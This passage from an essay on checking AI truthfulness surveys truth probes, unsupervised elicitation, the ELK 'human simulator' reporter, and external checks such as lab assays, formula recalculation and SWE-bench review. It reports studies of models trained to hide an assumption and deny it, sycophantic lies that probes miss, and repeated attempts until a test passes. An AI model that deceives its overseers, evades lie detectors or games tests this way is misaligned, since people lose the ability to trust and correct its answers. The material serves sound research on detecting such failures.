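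Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that CCS probes failed even with no added distraction, on plain sentences and their negations such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, and 50% is the lowest possible score when researchers choose the better of the two readings afterwards. The probe was detecting the word "not", which step 2 was meant to hide. In the model's last layer, its average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one.

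Stricter consistency conditions would exclude the added words and the negations, but not the beliefs of a consistent person, which obey the same logic as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such sets of beliefs, because this helps them predict what people with different politics, cultures or superstitions will write.

### What labels add

Researchers can instead train a probe on statements that someone has labelled true or false. The labels show which end of the direction corresponds to truth, and training on them penalizes a probe that sorts statements by the word "Banana". They also bring in information from outside the model, since someone had to find out that Tripoli is in Libya and that hyenas do not live in fresh water. The probe may still fail on statements that nobody has labelled.

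Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labelled statements from several topics and tested them on another. Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts but 37% to 41% on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

More varied training data may fix a probe's errors on negated statements, but people can label only statements whose truth they can find out. In nearly any set of clear, checkable statements, the true ones are also commonly believed and easy to verify online. If the labels contain a common mistake, a probe for common belief will even fit them better than a probe for truth.

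Later work explains some of the failures. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." They measured success by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on such sentences. But in layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which means they almost always rated false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. A probe that detected whether the city and country belong together would produce this pattern. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of sentence.

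Counting was harder. A probe trained on sentences about how many of two listed cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. So the activations contained usable information about the longer lists, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 billion to 9 billion weights and did not check whether the models could answer these questions correctly, so some probes may have failed because the models could not work out the answers.

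Other results are more favorable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a broad set of examination questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. How well a probe transfers also depends on which statements it is trained on. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes that sort statements into true, false and neither transferred well when trained on word definitions, which cover many subjects, and less well when trained on the locations of cities.

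Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile the results. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type generally worked on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its earlier answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all five types and the lies together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains both general and specialized truth directions, and that training on one type of statement tends to find a mixture of the two. They add that even a broadly trained probe may miss a new type of deception that was not in its training data.

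### Elicitation without labels

People cannot reliably label answers they cannot judge, so researchers have continued to work on unsupervised elicitation, which tries to get accurate answers from a model without supplying labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization. It uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations to search for a set of true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. This method was far more accurate than CCS, even when CCS was given its best layer and the better of its two readings.

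| Task | CCS | Internal coherence maximization |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Comparing answers to everyday requests (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The result on TruthfulQA is impressive because a method that found only popular opinion should do badly there. But these are standard test sets, in which truth may be the most prominent difference between the answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder test sets and used them to test CCS and several other methods, including a method similar to internal coherence maximization that needs less computation and a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers.

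When the prompt for a mathematics problem stated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Nearly every method sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to their answers on political value judgments, which have no agreed answer, as to those on mathematics. One test involved telling malicious computer commands from safe ones after training almost entirely on safe ones. The probe trained on number comparisons did best on this test. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-weight model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-weight one.

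Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had answer keys. There would be none in the uses that motivate the research, and a method that sorted statements by political leaning would produce labels that looked as orderly as correct ones.

### Do models represent propositions at all?

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that there is no truth to find in a model's activations, because current models represent tokens and only whole propositions can be true or false. Nothing inside a model could therefore keep its output true. The paper separates this from the problem of unreliable training text, which would remain even if models could represent truth. As evidence, it cites attempts to edit facts into models. In one case, correcting a model's answer about the capital of Namibia made it less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. The philosopher David Chalmers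 has suggested that a model's middle layers can represent propositions, but the paper considers whatever is there too unstable to count as propositions.

The probing results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this thesis. Whether "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true depends on how its words combine, and in the middle layers a single direction separates true sentences of this kind from false ones, both with and without the "not". The layers must therefore have computed something about the sentence as a whole. The editing results show that facts share weights, so changing one disturbs others, but this is compatible with the model representing each fact. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the more general argument that a system trained only to predict words cannot represent the world, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that tracking the truth may be a good way to predict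 words.

A probe may read information that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes those forecasts nor acts on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) accordingly counts an internal state as a belief only if the model uses it and it is also accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects.

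Ying and colleagues tested whether a smaller model, Llama-8B, uses truth directions by adding them to its activations as it answered factual questions. Most of the specialized directions slightly increased the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. Adding the directions mostly changed how strongly the model favored an answer rather than which one it favored. The model therefore seems to represent the truth of many statements, but there is only modest evidence that this affects its output. These findings fit a weaker version of the 2026 thesis, in which truth is present but does not constrain the output enough.

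### The translator and the simulator

Even if a model represents truth, a probe trained on people's labels may find something else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after various sequences of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. To predict that picture, the system has to represent the tampering, but a person watching the video will think the diamond is safe.

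Suppose the developers train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They use easy cases in which people can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A direct translator converts the system's own representation of the situation into an answer.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

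The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every training case, so they have the same loss unless the people who label the cases make a mistake. Then the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistake. The two give different answers only when the tampering fools people, in which case the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. The report considers richer training data and ways of favoring the translator, and constructs a counterexample to each.

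A probe might therefore track what is true, what the model treats as true, or what people would say is true.

| Statement and circumstances | True? | Does the model treat it as true? | Would people say it is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The diamond is in the vault", after tampering that the system predicted | No | No | Yes |
| "Sydney is Australia's capital", if nearly everyone had written so | No | Yes | Yes |
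| "The bridge is open", after the accident at 8:50 | No | Yes | No, if they are at the bridge |

Statements like the one about Paris, which make up most training sets for probes, cannot distinguish the three.

To test whether a probe detects what a model treats as true, researchers need cases in which the model outputs the opposite. In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to produce such cases by training 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version assumed that its user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The reasoning it wrote before each answer included both the assumption and the plan to deny it.

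The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers recognized as honest. Guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told the original models to lie, two probes and a detector based on output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to hide something, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

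Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity. To prove that a model treats a statement as false while asserting it, researchers must already have some way of detecting the lie. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that leave a visible trace, such as in the written reasoning or the French grammar.

A perfect direct translator would solve this problem and expose any output that contradicted the model's representation of the facts. But it would not have helped the driver who asked about the bridge, because the traffic system's internal state matched its output.

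## Checks that depend on the world

A check is external if its result would probably be different if the claim were false, for reasons that don't depend on the system's own answer. A camera at the bridge would have been such a check, and it would have helped the driver more than any analysis of the traffic system's internal state. At nine o'clock it would have shown the police turning cars away. If the truck had missed the barrier, the camera would have shown cars crossing.

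The location of the equipment does not matter. The camera would still provide an external check if engineers wired it into the traffic system, because its picture depends on what is happening at the bridge. A second language model on another company's computers may not provide one, since models that learned from the same text tend to make the same mistakes. Even a source that looks separate may get its information from the system. If the city's website takes the bridge's status from the traffic system, a driver who compares the two will find that they agree even when the system is wrong about the bridge.

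Independence comes in degrees, though. The second model may have read a report that the first never saw, and fog can make a camera's picture useless. So it helps to work out how much a particular result should change someone's confidence.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that a claim has a 70% chance of being true before anyone checks it, and that an external test passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Of 1,000 such claims, 700 are true and 665 of these pass. The other 300 are false and 30 of these pass. So 665 of the 695 claims that pass are true, or about 96%. In general, if *p* is the original probability, *t* the share of true claims that pass and *f* the share of false ones that pass, then

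P(true, given a pass) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Now suppose that the system reviews its own claims and passes 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones.

| Check | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Chance of truth after a pass | Chance of truth after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External test | 95% | 10% | 96% | 11% |
| Self-check | 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |

The two checks give the same results on true claims, so an engineer needs to test them on claims known to be false to find out which is better.

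Repeating the self-check would help only if the results were independent, and even then a claim would have to pass 42 times in a row to reach 96%. When a model reviews the same answer 42 times with the same weights, the results are far from independent.

A good test can still leave a lot of doubt about an unlikely claim. If 10% of the claims are true to begin with, a claim that passes the external test has only a 51% chance of being true.

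### Measurement and experiment

Protein design shows how much a measurement can add. Drug developers look for binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target such as a receptor on a cell, because they can block or activate the target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes models that design proteins using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. OpenAI said that 11% of the designs bound overall (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*). The other 89% had also looked promising enough to make, and only the laboratory results distinguished them from the designs that bound.

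*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports an experiment in which two of Anthropic's Claude models chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design programs and ranked 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins and measured their binding. Claude's ranking partly predicted the results. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, compared with 49% of those Claude had ranked first.

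Claude's ranking was therefore informative. It was based mainly on scores from programs that predict how two proteins fit together, but those scores did little to predict which targets the method would fail on. Median scores were 0.68 to 0.70 on the three least successful targets, where 4 of 210 designs bound, and 0.72 on a growth factor called VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 bound.

The laboratories did not know which model had produced a design or how Claude had ranked it. Adaptyv, one of the two laboratories, confirms that the designs arrived anonymized. If the technicians had known the ranking, they might have interpreted unclear signals more favorably for the designs Claude ranked highly, and the measurement would then have depended partly on Claude's own answer.

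Measurements can also be wrong. The two laboratories' initial results agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. A sixteenth target clumped together during the tests, so nobody could interpret the results for its 120 designs. An instrument also registered what looked like weak binding to a Nipah virus protein, but it registered the same signal with an unrelated protein, which showed that a change in the solution had caused the signal.

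An experiment also tests only the claim it was designed to test. Nobody determined the structure of any of these proteins while it was attached to its target, so where each one attaches is still a prediction.

### Running code

When the output is a program or a formula, running it is an easy way to test it. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes an AI agent from the company Leni that edits spreadsheets. The model writes formulas with a tool that does not calculate them, so it does not receive their results. After it saves the workbook, a separate program, LibreOffice, recalculates every formula. A small model trained for the purpose then compares the results with the user's request and flags any mismatch for the first model to fix.

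Leni tested the agent on 400 tasks with known answers, and this check ran on 397 of them.

| | Workbook right | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No mismatch found | 357 | 32 |
| Mismatch flagged | 0 | 8 |

All eight flags marked real errors, and the model repaired six of them. A flag was therefore strong evidence of an error. Passing the check added little evidence that a workbook was right, because about 90% of the workbooks were right before the check and about 92% of those that passed were right.

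The recalculation is external because a formula's result does not depend on what the model expected. But LibreOffice has no information about what the user wanted, so if a formula adds up the wrong column, LibreOffice will add up that column without error. Only the comparison with the request can reveal the mistake, and a language model made that comparison. Dastidar has not yet worked out how many of the 32 misses arose in the comparison.

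When the model that wrote the workbook also made the comparison, the number of repaired workbooks fell from six to two. This suggests that a model judges its own work too kindly, but the result comes from a single run by a company evaluating its own product. The small model also had special training, and Leni did not try a large model that had no part in writing the workbook, so either the small model's independence or its training could explain the difference.

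Software tests have a similar weakness. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent changes code to fix real problems from open-source projects, and a program runs tests on the result. Researchers at the organization METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 changes written by AI. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. daily.dev's summary of the study, which has the same title, reports that acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated scores.

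Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, but The Decoder reports that many failed to fix the underlying problem. The tests ran the code in particular situations and the faults appeared in others, just as a factoring program can work on 14 and fail on 13. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work in response to the reviewers, so newer agents given that chance may do better.

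Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI points out that programmers usually write a project's tests to confirm one particular change, so a different solution may fail them even if it is equally correct.

A test loses much of its value if a system can keep trying until it passes. Suppose that each wrong program has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others. After 20 wrong programs, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A user who sees only the pass, and not the failed attempts before it, will have far too much confidence in the program.

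### Looking things up

A system can also search for documents, which may contain information that its training text lacked. If the police had posted a notice at 8:55 that the bridge was closed, the traffic system could have found it by searching.

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) distinguishes a faithful model, whose output agrees with its evidence, from a factual one, whose evidence is also correct. If the traffic system's search had found only the keeper's message from 8:40, "The bridge is open" would have been faithful to the evidence but false. Comparing an answer with a document checks faithfulness, and it provides evidence of truth to the extent that the document's contents depend on the facts.

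Models are often poor at making even that comparison themselves. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, tested models on questions that require combining facts from several passages. A model answered one step at a time, and each step stated a single relation between two things, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A second model, trained on examples of good and bad steps, checked whether the passages supported each step and explained any problem so that the first could revise it. This raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points over the best alternative. When the models checked their own steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%.

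Having the evidence was therefore not enough, because the models' verdicts on their own steps depended on it too loosely. The gain also came under favorable conditions, since the researchers had first removed the 3% to 14% of questions in each set for which they could not find a fully supported path to the answer.

Search results can also agree without providing independent evidence, if the pages all repeat one mistaken report. The model may even have learned the mistake from that report.

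### Accepting a false assurance

Even a good source of evidence is of little use to a model that cannot tell when the source is wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this problem with static analyzers, programs that look for faults in code without running it. They collected 916 pairs of functions (short sections of a program), one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. They asked language models whether each function was safe, and varied the analyzer notes supplied with it.

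Some of the notes were false assurances, such as a claim that line 12 checked that a number was not negative, when it only ended the function. The models had the code and could have refuted such notes by reading the line. But DeepSeek's deepseek-chat caught 64% of flawed functions when given false assurances, down from 75% when given true notes about the same operations. The largest drop for any model was 19 percentage points.

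False alarms did not make any model significantly less accurate. When a note wrongly stated that a repaired function still lacked a check, deepseek-chat looked for the check, often found it, and correctly cleared 79% of the functions instead of 67%. In a follow-up with seven new models, false assurances shifted verdicts towards the notes' claims by 16 percentage points more than false alarms did.

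An assurance gives a model a reason to stop looking, unlike a warning, which gives it something to look for. Telling the models to treat assurances sceptically seemed to work at first but failed on new data. In another test, deepseek-chat checked each note against the code separately and was then shown which notes had failed. This raised its accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs. The gain for a second model was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

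### Human judgement

People can look at a bridge directly, and they can often describe what they wanted from a program better than any specification does. METR's maintainers understood what the change was for, so they noticed faults that the tests had missed.

The maintainers were not perfectly consistent, so METR used human-written changes as a baseline to measure how much their decisions varied. The finding that they would have rejected half of the passing changes takes that variation into account. People also defer to machines much as Liu and Gao's models did. In their review of earlier research, Liu and Gao describe two errors people make when relying on automated aids: following incorrect advice and missing problems that the aid did not flag.

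People rely less on a machine's recommendation when they are asked to make their own decision before seeing it. This also makes the check more independent, because their first judgement cannot depend on the machine's answer. Explanations can make people rely on a machine too much, but they reduce that overreliance when checking the output is easier than solving the problem alone.

### Does every reading become another symbol?

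Kant objected that people can compare a judgment only with another judgment, and a similar objection can be made about machines. The camera's picture reaches the traffic system as a list of numbers, which the system can compare only with its other symbols. If it needs a second reading to confirm the first, that reading will also arrive as symbols and need a third to confirm it. On this view, an external check becomes an internal one as soon as the system receives the result.

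But a reading can carry information about the bridge even if nobody has certified it. The argument against internal checks depended on the system being in the same state whether the bridge was open or closed. Connecting the camera changes that, because it produces different numbers when there are police on the bridge than when cars are moving. If the camera indicates the bridge's status correctly 95% of the time, a system that follows it will be right just as often, even if it has no estimate of the camera's accuracy.

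A thermostat likewise turns on the heating in a cold room without proof that its sensor is sound. Reliabilists would say that a dependable connection, like the one between the sensor and the room's temperature, is enough for knowledge. Bouyamourn similarly describes a grounded language model as one that is "causally connected to its environment".

This answers the claim that readings add nothing, but it does not explain how the system could establish that its camera is working this morning. If the picture had frozen at 8:40, the system would again have been in the same state whether the bridge was open or closed. Bouyamourn requires that what a factual model learns from its sensors be unbiased, but, as with the bridge records, someone would have to visit the bridge to check.

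A second instrument that fails for different reasons can expose many faults. If the external test from the earlier example is followed by an equally good one whose errors are independent, only 1% of false claims will pass both. A claim that passes both then has a 99.5% chance of being true, up from 96% after one test, although neither test establishes that the other is reliable. The two protein laboratories had this advantage because they produced the proteins and attached them to their instruments in different ways. But if the same fault could affect both tests, the second might add nothing, and someone has to judge how likely such a fault is.

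Adding more instruments would not satisfy a determined sceptic, but most people can stop when the remaining doubts are too small to affect what they do.

### Answers that people cannot check

People increasingly ask AI systems questions they could not answer themselves. A patient may be unable to judge a diagnosis, and even an expert could not tell whether a protein will bind from its sequence alone. Finding such an answer convincing is not an external check, because the reader's approval depends mostly on what the answer says. If well-written false answers convince the reader 90% of the time, that approval is no better evidence than the self-check in the table.

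The danger grows if developers use that approval to train the system. Training can then favor answers that people would believe over answers that are true, as Christiano and colleagues' diamond example illustrates.

One remedy is to test something that follows from the answer. In the Claude experiment, a laboratory could make each protein and measure it, so nobody had to judge the designs by reading them. A reader who cannot follow a long proof can have Lean check it, if the formal statement is right. A reader can also compare a forecast with what happens, though this may take years.

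Another remedy is to divide an answer into claims small enough for a person to check. This works badly if the answer leaves something out. In a preliminary study of 30 pairs of functions, Liu and Gao found that almost everything deepseek-chat wrote about specific lines of code was correct. Its errors were omissions and mistakes in weighing what it had found, so a reviewer who confirmed each statement could still have accepted a wrong verdict.

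When checking every answer is impractical, people can check a random sample. If an expert checks 100 answers and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%, because a system with a 3% error rate would answer 100 questions without a mistake only about 5% of the time. This gives a user good reason to trust the unchecked answers, as long as they are to questions of the same kind.

A sample of checked answers cannot include questions that nobody can check. A system that is right about 99% of the bridges inspectors can visit may be much less accurate about a bridge in a war zone, where its sources are older and fewer. Its record elsewhere is some evidence, but how much depends on how similar the cases are, which people have to judge from what they know about the sources. Until someone can reach the bridge, people may have to plan both for the system being right and for it being wrong.
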